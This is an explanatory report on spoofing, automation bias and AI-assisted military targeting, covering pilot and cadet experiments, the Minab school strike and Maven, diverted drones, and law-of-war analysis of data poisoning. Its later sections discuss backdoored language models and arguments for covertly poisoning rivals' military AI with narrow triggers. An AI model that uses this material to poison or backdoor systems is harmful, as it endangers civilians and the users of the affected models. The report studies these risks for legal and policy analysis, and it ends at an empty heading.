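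A pilot who mistakes spoofing for a failed receiver may switch to a spare, which receives the same false signals. In the simulator, a student who believed the false speed might dive to regain speed the aircraft had never lost, which the researchers classed as dangerous. More experienced students had better outcomes and were more likely to radio for help when unsure. The researchers do not report how many flights ended well or badly overall. They also left air traffic controllers and all automatic warnings out of the simulation, either of which might have helped.

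The airline pilots in the glide path test also reached different diagnoses. Of the 26 who abandoned the landing, eight worked out that only the glide path was wrong and kept using the landing system's left-right guidance. Six landed by eye, two asked controllers to guide them by radar, and one used a different radio beacon. The other nine switched to a GPS approach, which was safe in the simulator, but an attacker who could falsify the glide path signal near an airport might well falsify GPS signals there too.

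### Advice from an algorithm or an analyst

People who review targets often receive a proposed classification with the image and have to decide whether to believe it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, handle such advice. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets they invited completed the experiment for a few bonus points on a course.

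The comparison group came from an earlier survey experiment, in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task in 2022 to 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The group consisted of the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each participant looked at ten aircraft, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds, and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had to judge by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. In most trials, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, but they chose at random whether the advice was right, so the description did not indicate its accuracy.

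The table gives the share of answers that participants changed, in per cent.

| Adviser | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 12.1 | 6.5 |
| Human analyst | 11.1 | 6.1 |
| Described as extensively tested | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| Described as still in testing | 11.4 | 4.6 |

Elsewhere the paper gives overall rates about twice as high, 23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets, so the differences between the groups are more reliable than the exact percentages. Both groups responded similarly to the algorithm and the analyst. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but the description made hardly any difference to the young members of the public. In the full nine-country sample, people did follow advisers described as well tested significantly more.

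Using only the easier pictures, in which all the distinguishing features were visible, Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often participants abandoned a correct answer because the algorithm gave a wrong one. The public did so in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent, but these figures include trials in which the algorithm was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the rates were 18.2 and 8.3 per cent.

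The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, who did barely better than chance (50 per cent). People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, so some of the public's apparent automation bias may have been sensible. But the difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

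The rates also understate the gap between the public and the cadets in one way, because only participants who start with the right answer can be persuaded to abandon it. If participants began the easier trials with the right answer as often as they did in practice, wrong advice changed the minds of about a third of the members of the public who were initially right, but only about a tenth of the cadets who were.

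Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the cadets' caution, but they did not test this. The 2022 survey had found that people with a little knowledge of AI were more prone to automation bias than people with a lot. In the new comparison, however, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in sex, with men making up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the public sample. Language models became widely used in the three years between the surveys. The researchers argue that this hardly matters for recognising aircraft, but it could have changed how much people trust an algorithm's advice.

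### Ignoring a system that is right

Endsley's third level is anticipation, such as judging after a false alarm whether the next alarm will be real. Participants in these experiments were not asked to make such predictions, but the airline pilots' actions suggest what they expected.

In a second test, Smith and colleagues set off a false ground-proximity warning to pull up when the aircraft was about 500 feet above the ground on the approach to Birmingham. Twenty of the 30 pilots broke off the landing, many of them automatically, and the other ten landed. When the warning sounded again on the second approach, only one of the 20 broke off the landing. Eight landed despite the warning, and 11 switched the system off. In all, 12 pilots switched it off, and none of them would have trusted it later in the flight.

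Those who ignored the second warning were right to do so, because they knew where they were and the ground was not dangerous. Some said they would have been more likely to obey it at an airport surrounded by difficult terrain.

The third test concerned the collision-avoidance system, which warns of nearby aircraft and, if one gets too close, orders the pilot to climb or descend. The researchers made it report aircraft that did not exist. Twenty-six of the 30 pilots turned off the orders, after an average of four or five false ones. Fifteen of them kept the basic traffic warnings, but 11 went on to shut the system down. Two pilots returned to the airport they had left. Three others suspected that the alerts were false but kept obeying them, because they thought turning the orders off was more dangerous.

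A pilot who obeys a false order from the collision-avoidance system may fly towards a real aircraft or injure people walking about the cabin, while one who shuts the system down loses the last automatic protection against a collision. Twenty-nine of the 30 pilots felt at least some distrust of the system during the attack. The researchers do not report a test with a genuine alert afterwards, so the experiment shows how quickly pilots gave up the protection but not how often they would have missed a real danger.

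False alarms also cost money. Smith and colleagues estimated that a missed approach burned $77 of extra fuel in a Boeing 737 and $205 in a larger 777, at 2019 prices, not counting the cost of flying the approach again. Diverting to another airport can cost an airline £10,000 to £80,000.

As in the search for patched training images, most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. If ten of 1,000 drones were spoofed, and operators missed 17 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the rest, about 95 per cent of their alarms would be false, and a commander would soon have reason to ignore them.

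An attacker can benefit from planting false data even after operators learn to recognise it. If an enemy repeatedly plants false aircraft on an air-defence display, operators who have learned to spot them may dismiss a real aircraft as another fake. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* rejected correct data from their own combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of the harm that disbelief can do, though they attribute the crew's error to extreme stress, not to earlier false alarms.

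The West Point experiment is more informative about automation bias than about distrust. Kahn and colleagues report that participants failed to follow correct advice from the algorithm in 45.1 per cent of trials among the public and 44.4 per cent among cadets, and they call this algorithm aversion. But the advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so these figures would mean that both groups rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten. More likely, the figures include many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

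### Military users and poisoned models

None of these experiments tested how military users respond to a poisoned model. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Its participants were cadets, and the algorithm advising them was wrong at random in about half the trials, whereas a model with a backdoor would be right nearly all the time until the trigger appeared.

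That difference probably makes a backdoor harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The cadets' habit of trusting well-tested systems is sensible in general, but it would not help here because a backdoor can survive ordinary tests.

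The volunteers also risked nothing. The time limits put some pressure on the cadets, but no one would die if they misidentified an aircraft. Some of the student pilots did things in the simulator that would have been dangerous in a real flight. But at least 27 of the 30 airline pilots said after each test that they would have acted the same way in a real aircraft. This is somewhat reassuring, although they were answering the person who had run the experiment.

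Most participants worked alone, whereas a ship's bridge or a targeting cell has several people who can correct one another or repeat the same mistake. *PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions* (Castro, 2022) came closer to military practice by having whole navigation teams from the Portuguese navy steer a simulated ship with normal signals, under spoofing and under jamming. A navigation team can check its position against the coast, but someone reviewing a target from a distant headquarters may have no independent view of it. Only an investigation can establish what reviewers could have checked before a particular strike, such as the one on Minab.

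The West Point experiment also tested only one kind of mistake, accepting a wrong recommendation. People can fail to act because the system gave no warning. For example, if a poisoned model leaves a clinic off the map, the analyst has no label to question. The experiment's design could not measure this second kind of mistake.

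## Investigations of civilian harm after false, missing or outdated data

Investigators who suspect that false data killed civilians have to establish whether someone planted the data, whether software passed it on to the people or machines that acted on it, and whether that harmed civilians. The table gives the answers for seven cases. None has a clear yes to all three questions, and in Minab, where by far the most people died, nobody has reported any planted data.

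| Case | Planted false data? | Passed on by a machine aid? | Harm to civilians? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School in Minab, Iran, February 2026 | None reported; the target record was out of date | Reportedly yes, by target databases and Maven | At least 156 killed |
| Drone that hit a Latvian oil depot, May 2026 | Yes, according to Lithuania | Only by the drone's own navigation | Damage to the depot |
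| Drone shot down over Estonia, May 2026 | Yes, according to Lithuania | Only by the drone's own navigation | None reported |
| Drone alert in Vilnius, May 2026 | Probably; Lithuania blames Russian interference | Only by the drone's own navigation | Residents sent to shelters, airport closed |
| Air ambulance near Ruidoso, New Mexico, May 2026 | No; the aircraft lost GPS during military tests | No false reading reported | Four killed, cause undetermined |
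| Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, December 2024 | Jamming, with signs of spoofing | Not established | 38 killed after missile damage |
| Patriot batteries in the Iraq war, 2003 | No | Yes, by the batteries' own software | None; three military aircrew killed |

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Death counts differ, but in all of them most of the dead were children. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) gives the Iranian officials' count of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, counts at least 157. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the same total, including 123 children,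 to a UN fact-finding mission. Some reports give a total of 168, while Iranian state media gave 168 as the number of children alone.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. It was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), an account of a 7 July CNN report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, describes a 2016 image in which the school has its own entrance and a December 2025 image in which people are playing in the yard. The images are the firmest evidence in the case because anyone who has them can check what they show. A record that treated the whole site as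 one military compound might have been defensible in 2013 but was wrong by 2016.

According to Human Rights Watch (2026), accurate guided weapons caused the damage, so it is unlikely that missiles lost their guidance and landed at random. This doesn't quite rule out spoofing, which could in theory shift several missiles by the same distance. But The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school was on an American target list, probably because of an intelligence error, which would explain the strike without anything having diverted the missiles.

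An outside investigation by the UN mission reached a similar conclusion. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission found that US forces had aimed at the school building and rejected the idea that they hit it by accident while attacking the base. American sources call the strike an accident in the sense that the military was mistaken about what the building was, so the two accounts can both be true. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission considered US forces reckless, which is a different accusation from knowingly attacking a school.

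The mission worked from satellite images, videos, photographs and dozens of interviews. Iran did not give it free access to the country and answered only about a quarter of its requests for information. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the mission also wrote to Washington three times without a reply. The mission could therefore establish much more about the site than about how American officers chose it. A State Department official told CNN that the Trump administration dismissed the report as not credible.

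The outdated record explains only the Minab strike. The mission also examined a strike on the same day that hit a sports centre and homes in Lamerd, another southern city, and killed 22 civilians. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives the mission's total for both strikes as at least 178 deaths, which leaves 156 for Minab, while EconoTimes reports 157.

### Reports from the Pentagon's inquiry

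The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October 2026, almost eight months after the strike. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base. In a July reconstruction by AP (2026), a US official said the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of the school. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

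US forces normally assess a strike in three stages. In the first two, analysts check basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. These checks are a poor test of target data, because a missile that destroys a wrongly labelled building has still hit its intended target. In the third stage, analysts examine all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that analysts finished the first two stages within a week and that the results pointed to US responsibility, but nobody had ordered the third by early July.

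A US official told CNN that a separate, independent inquiry had replaced the third stage. Its investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike and sent their findings to Central Command in April. The official said the delay since then was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. CNN's other sources said the inquiry did not rule out the third stage, and one said both could have happened at the same time.

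The Decoder, citing the LA Times, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

The other failure concerns warnings that commanders did have. Yuan reports that two target databases, the older MIDB and the newer MARS, clearly indicated that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. But Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets as war approached, and analysts updated the most threatening ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Much of the information on lower-priority targets was still out of date when the war began, in some cases by ten years. Two of CNN's sources said that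 senior commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency".

These accounts leave it unclear how much anyone in the chain of command knew about the school. A warning that a record is old does not show what has changed, but the 2019 note might have. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the analyst's concerns "were ignored", which implies that somebody received them. According to The Decoder, nobody who chose targets received them. The military needs to connect its tools if the note never arrived, but better software would not have helped if somebody read it and went ahead.

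The age of the satellite images doesn't fully explain the mistake either. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the school had been behind its own wall for at least three years, so a careful viewer could have seen that the site was divided. The label in the database was probably older than the images. Newer images would have helped only if someone had compared them with the label.

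The claim that the target record was out of date is well supported. Several news organisations heard this from their own sources, and the satellite images are consistent with it. The account of the ignored warnings comes from fewer people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), like Yuan, repeats what three sources told CNN, so it doesn't independently confirm the account.

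None of these reports mentions an enemy altering the record. A false label planted in the same database would presumably have reached the target list the same way, and with a recent date it wouldn't have triggered a warning about its age. Minab is therefore strong evidence of what a wrong record can do once it is in the system, but it provides no evidence of how easily an attacker could put one there.

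### Maven's disputed role

Bloomberg investigated Maven's role and spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's report, these people said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

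If that is right, Maven passed on an error already in the records. Officers working from the same records without Maven could have chosen the same building. The software may still have mattered by leaving less time for someone to notice the mistake. To show this, investigators would need to know how often the slower process caught outdated records.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a broader dispute. The White House said all the targets were legitimate, news organisations reported destroyed civilian buildings, and critics concluded that relying too heavily on AI had caused targeting errors. A destroyed building is evidence of harm, but it does not show whether software or a person made the mistake. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure indicates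 the workload, but not which part of the system proposed the school.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry, but Bloomberg didn't report otherwise. A person who makes the final decision can still get it wrong because of what the software recommended.

The reports also give two different explanations of why people accepted the target. One is that they trusted Maven too much, which would be automation bias. The other is that commanders skipped a required check to save time, which they could have done even if they thought little of Maven. Both may have happened at different levels, with senior commanders approving old records and staff below them assuming that anything on the list was sound. In that case, they followed the machine's recommendation but disregarded its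 warning about the age of the records.

Maven's logs might show whether the warning in the database also appeared on the screen of the person reviewing the target, and how long that person spent on the target. If the warning disappeared when the data moved between programs, reviewers had less reason for doubt than the commanders who knew about the warning.

### Targeting procedure after Minab

The findings have not been published, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has changed how it checks targets. In his letter, Kaine asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, who reviews the target afterwards, and why the school had stayed on the list for years. He requested answers by 14 August. Representative Jason Crow wrote on 13 October to ask for the inquiry's status and a release date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned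 to delay publication until after the midterm elections.

CNN's report gives some reason to doubt that the military corrected its procedures privately. Its sources said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from the interviews and that only a handful of officers could see it. Commanders who were still striking targets in Iran could have used that information to avoid repeating the mistake.

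The reported failures suggest two fairly obvious changes: linking analysts' notes to the target database and blocking any target whose record is overdue for checking. The first requires little beyond connecting old systems. The second would have removed many lower-priority targets from the first day's list, so commanders under pressure to supply targets would presumably have resisted it. A warning would give no protection if commanders could bypass it when they were in a hurry.

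### Ukrainian drones diverted by false signals

In the Baltic cases, Lithuania does allege planted data. It said in May 2026 that Russia was using false satellite navigation signals to steer Ukrainian attack drones away from targets in Russia and into NATO countries. In the article on these drones mentioned earlier, Livingstone lists three incidents that month. On 7 May a drone hit an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 patrolling for NATO shot one down over Estonia, the first time an allied jet had shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone. The next day a drone alert in Vilnius, Lithuania's capital, sent people to shelters, closed the airport and emptied parliament.

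Lithuania's explanation is plausible because the interference increases when Ukrainian drones fly towards Russia, and trials have shown that false signals can move a drone. But neither fact proves what happened to a particular drone. Jamming can also send a drone off course, since one that loses its position may continue on an increasingly inaccurate estimate. If the drone's memory survived, investigators could distinguish spoofing from jamming by checking the positions it recorded. False but consistent positions would indicate spoofing, and a gap would suggest jamming. The distinction affects whether the incident counts as evidence of harm from false data.

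The drone's navigation acted on the false signals without human input, so no decision-support system was involved in the diversion. The false data didn't mislead the people defending the airspace, and the F-16 pilot over Estonia was dealing with a real drone in its real position. The defenders' harder problem was to work out who had launched it and whether it was there on purpose, which they couldn't tell from a radar track.

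On 29 May a Russian drone hit an apartment block in Galați, Romania, and wounded two people. In the same article, Livingstone distinguishes this strike from the Baltic incidents because Russia launched the drone and nobody there attributes its course to spoofing. Including it among the diverted drones would attribute the injuries to false signals, which are not known to have caused them.

### The air ambulance near Ruidoso

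Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, a medical aircraft crashed into a ridge 9,950 feet (about 3,030 metres) high in the Capitan Mountains, near Ruidoso, New Mexico. All four people aboard died. The US military was running powerful GPS jamming tests at the nearby White Sands Missile Range, where the Texas researchers had spoofed a drone in 2012.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, published a preliminary report in August. According to *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians* (Vincent, 2026), the report describes an abrupt loss of GPS during the flight but gives no probable cause. The investigation was still open on 6 November. Lisa Dyer, who heads the GPS Innovation Alliance, said that the pilot and others in the area had reported jamming to air traffic control.

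The pilot therefore knew that GPS was unreliable, which usually makes jamming less dangerous than spoofing. If the loss of GPS did contribute to the crash, knowing about it was not enough to prevent the crash. At night in the mountains, a pilot without GPS may have little else to navigate by. Many terrain warning systems also compare the aircraft's GPS position with a stored map of the ground, so jamming can make their warnings less reliable when the pilot most needs them.

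The timing makes jamming an obvious possible cause but doesn't establish that it caused the crash. Investigators must still determine which instruments were working, whether the aircraft was already on a dangerous course when it lost GPS, and whether weather, fatigue or a mechanical fault played a part. Other aircraft in the area met the same interference and did not crash, but they may have been flying higher or over flatter ground, so this doesn't rule out jamming.

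The military and the Federal Aviation Administration warn pilots of planned tests through official notices. Dyer said that a safety database contains cases in which nobody issued a notice, and others in which the interference caused serious problems despite a notice. In some of those latter cases, pilots hoped that controllers would ask the military to stop. The Alliance wants tests moved to a larger range. Its main interest is protecting GPS, so it isn't neutral about the risk, but its proposal doesn't depend on what caused this crash. An Army spokesperson declined to comment during the investigation.

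### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet flying from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, lost GPS and failed to land there in fog. An explosion near the aircraft then damaged its controls. The crew flew it across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau, in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard.

Kazakhstan's preliminary report, published in February 2025, described holes in the aircraft made by metal objects that were not part of it. In October 2025 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that two Russian air-defence missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft while Russia was responding to Ukrainian drones. He also mentioned technical failures in the air-defence system.

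The tracking service Flightradar24 found that the aircraft had its GPS jammed near Grozny and saw signs of spoofing. The interference may have contributed indirectly, because a crew without GPS has to use older, less precise landing aids, and a failed approach keeps an aircraft longer in airspace where missile crews are looking for drones. But the missiles did the fatal damage, and losing GPS does not by itself make an airliner look like a drone on radar.

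Investigators would need the air-defence unit's records to attribute the deaths to false data. These should show whether its equipment classified the airliner as a drone, whether the crew had the flight's identity and position, and whether they fired at the aircraft or at something near it. The "technical failures" that Putin mentioned could refer to a wrong label on a screen or a missile that malfunctioned after launch.

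### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The role of a machine aid is clearer in two Patriot shootdowns during the 2003 Iraq war, although no enemy had planted false data. A Patriot air-defence battery tracks objects by radar, and its software classifies them for the crew. In March, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men aboard. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

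The British board of inquiry into the Tornado found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered such missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery's crew checked for the automatic radio reply that identifies friendly aircraft but received none, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little other information to check the classification against. They thought they were under attack and had very little time to decide.

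The missing reply seemed to confirm the false classification, although it had a separate cause. Both were weak evidence, because many objects could meet such broad criteria and an aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile or may have a broken transmitter. An enemy who wanted a battery to fire on its own side would try to create the same combination, but here poor design and an equipment fault produced it without an attack.

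In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The crew in Kuwait had itself decided to fire, so more control would help only if crews also had better information.

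## Legal analysis of poisoning and spoofing in war

No treaty on the conduct of war has specific rules for data poisoning or sensor spoofing. Lawyers therefore apply the general rules of international humanitarian law, which governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Many of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states.

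### The rules and the states they bind

Article 37 of the Protocol permits ruses but forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Ruses, such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, mislead the enemy without breaking the law of war. Perfidy means leading enemies to believe that the law protects them or obliges them to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that belief. The Ukrainian Red Cross's *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives the example of a fighter who pretends to be wounded and then kills a person who comes to help.

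Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, they must call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The article also requires constant care to spare civilians in every military operation, even one that is not an attack. Under Article 36, a state that develops or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

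By April 2010, 169 states had accepted the Protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign, so it does not bind any of the three main parties to the 2026 war.

Customary law binds states even without a treaty. It arises from what states consistently do because they accept it as law. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that a 2005 ICRC study found both the permission for ruses and the ban on perfidy to be customary. The study reached the same conclusion about the duty to verify targets, but its list of customary rules includes no duty to review new weapons. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. It also takes a narrower view of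 the customary ban on perfidy and does not think it covers capturing an enemy.

### A false radar echo that hides a tank

Suppose a transmitter sends false echoes to an enemy radar, so that a tank appears to be a kilometre from its real position. This is a ruse, because it misleads the enemy about where the tank is without claiming any legal protection for it. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) cites a manual on air and missile warfare that lists false electronic, optical and acoustic signals as examples of ruses.

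The case is harder if the false position is in a residential street. During the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik presumes that the British wanted to draw bombs away from military targets, not to destroy homes. An army that plants a false tank among houses may have the same aim, but it must still take constant care to spare the residents. If it can foresee that they will be hit, it may have to take all the precautions required of an attacker, even though the enemy fires the shells.

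### A forged signal from a hospital aircraft

A military helicopter that transmits a forged signal to pass as a hospital aircraft is claiming legal protection. *Scenario 15*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists four conditions for perfidy. The deception must concern a protection under the law of war, invite the enemy to trust in that protection, intentionally betray that trust, and result in someone's death, injury or capture. If an air-defence officer holds fire because of the signal and the helicopter then kills the officer, the deception meets all four conditions.

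If the helicopter only uses the signal to escape, nobody comes to harm and the ban on perfidy does not apply. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that the current law therefore fails in its purpose of stopping false claims of protection from eroding the law of war. But Article 38 forbids the improper use of protective emblems and signals even if nobody is hurt. An annex to the Protocol provides for light, radio and electronic signals that identify medical aircraft, so imitating one would clearly breach Article 38. It is less clear whether sending an ordinary ADS-B message with an air ambulance's registration would too. CCDCOE describes a similar doubt about whether the ban on improper use covers digital messages that falsely appear to come from the Red Cross.

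Lawyers also disagree about whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. In one of CCDCOE's examples, hackers kill a commander by posing as a medical provider to the commander's wireless insulin pump. Some experts think deceiving a computer is enough, while others think a human must be deceived. Kwik holds the second view, arguing that a machine only executes its program, but considers the argument for perfidy stronger when an operator sees the false label and cancels a strike. Showing an officer a false hospital aircraft on a screen is therefore more likely to count as perfidy than deceiving an autonomous gun in the same way.

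The deceiver's knowledge also matters. An army may discover that a pattern on its uniforms stops enemy software from reporting its soldiers, without knowing whether the software labels them as trees or as Red Cross staff. It would be hard to show that the army intended to abuse the Red Cross's protection.

Some false labels do great damage without involving any protected status. CCDCOE also describes a hypothetical case in which a state hacks its enemy's force-tracking system and swaps the symbols for the two armies. The enemy's pilots suspend an air strike, and their own troops die as a result. Someone might make a similar swap on a shared map like Maven's. This is not perfidy, because the law of war does not protect soldiers from friendly fire. It might breach the ban on misusing the enemy's flags, uniforms and emblems, but experts disagree about whether a symbol on a screen is an emblem.

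### Poisoned data that misclassifies civilians

Someone who poisons an enemy's system so that it will kill civilians breaks the law, even if the enemy fires the weapon. *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik's post on Articles of War, the blog of West Point's Lieber Institute, gives a fictional example. An army hands out turtle figurines at a market in an occupied town, knowing that the occupier's automatic guns will misidentify them as rifles. The guns shoot dozens of people on their way home. Kwik treats handing out the figurines as an attack on civilians, which Article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids.

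The legal position is less clear when the poisoner has some other aim, because it depends on whether the poisoning counts as an "attack", which the Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. If it does, the poisoner must verify targets and weigh civilian harm. Altering a file is not violent in itself, but many states and legal experts now count operations that foreseeably cause death, injury or damage as attacks. The table shows how Kwik applies this test to the manipulation of AI systems.

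| Aim of the manipulation | Is it an attack by the manipulator? |
|---|---|
| Make the enemy fire on its own forces | Yes |
| Make the enemy fire on civilians | Yes, and it is unlawful |
| Make the enemy waste fire on anything at all | Yes, if physical harm is foreseeable |
| Make the system overlook real targets | Usually not, though a broader definition of "attack" could include it |
| Make the system less accurate in general | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

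Kwik considers poisoning less likely than most other manipulation to count as an attack, because the poisoner cannot know when, where or how the enemy will use the system. A backdoor is the most likely to count as one, because its author controls the trigger. The two may be hard to distinguish in practice. If a backdoor causes errors even without its trigger, as the TNO backdoor often did, a poisoner who intended a precise effect could endanger people at random.

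The Oslo Manual, an expert guide from 2020, leaves more of the responsibility with the system's owner. It treats hackers as attackers if they choose the target or intend indiscriminate strikes, but not if they only foresee such strikes. Kwik would extend the attacker's duties to hackers who only foresee the strikes, because even a careful owner may be unable to detect the manipulation before it does harm.

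The same disagreement exists over jamming and spoofing. In *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), Maxime Nijs imagines a state that jams the GPS of drones flying towards its headquarters, causing one to hit an apartment block. Nijs argues that the jamming is an attack on the drones, because the defender can foresee that some will crash. Deaths in the apartment block are then incidental harm, which the defender must weigh against the benefit of stopping the drones. In a crowded city, the defender may have to shoot the drones down instead, if that is feasible and would endanger fewer people. A defender who spoofed the drones to steer them into civilian buildings would plainly break the law.

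William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, disagrees about the jamming. In Articles of War's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), Boothby suggests that merely deflecting a weapon is not a violent act, so the state that fired it remains the attacker. A state that takes full control of the weapon and uses it becomes an attacker. Boothby's reading makes it easier to defend a headquarters quickly, but Nijs's gives more protection to people living near it, because it requires the defender to consider where the drones may fall.

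Drones that come down in a country outside the war, like those that Lithuania says Russia diverted, also raise a question about the United Nations Charter's ban on using force. Boothby leaves open whether the state that launched the weapon, the state that deflected it or both would breach the ban.

### The argument over covert poisoning

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025) that the United States should secretly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia, including in peacetime. The operations would be covert actions under American law, which requires the president to authorise them and Congress to be told. Poisoning takes fewer resources than finding and repairing the damage, and an enemy who stops trusting its software may return to slower human analysis.

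Conti accepts that the law of war does not formally apply before a conflict, but would use its principles as a guide. Conti recommends that poisoners target military systems, avoid those that support civilian infrastructure, and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. American authorisation does not settle whether an operation is lawful under international law. Conti also lists misfires as a way poisoning could weaken an enemy, but a misfired weapon may hit civilians.

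In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, doubts that an attacker who poisons data can confine the effects, and treats poisoning differently from ordinary sabotage. Contaminated petrol soon stops one army's vehicles, but poisoned data may do harm years later. Civilian and military developers reuse and share data sets, so the poisoned data can reach hospitals or aid organisations, and its effects may be impossible to remove from a trained model. White finds no solid precedent for dealing with this.

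Timing also creates a legal gap. During a war, the ordinary rules cover a poisoned system and may cover the poisoning itself. If the poisoning took place in peacetime, later harm does not bring the poisoning under those rules retroactively. White proposes filling the gap with the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision that the principles of humanity still protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. White acknowledges that most lawyers apply the clause only in armed conflict and that it does not provide detailed rules.

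The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in language models suggest that the narrow triggers Conti wants are possible in some systems. But even if the trigger is narrow, another developer could still train a civilian model on the same poisoned data.

*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) treats data corruption as an emerging military strategy that could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. It notes that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. Such use makes it harder to follow Conti's advice to target only military systems, because poisoning such a model to protect a base would also mean tampering with a product that civilians use.

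### When a deceived commander strikes civilians

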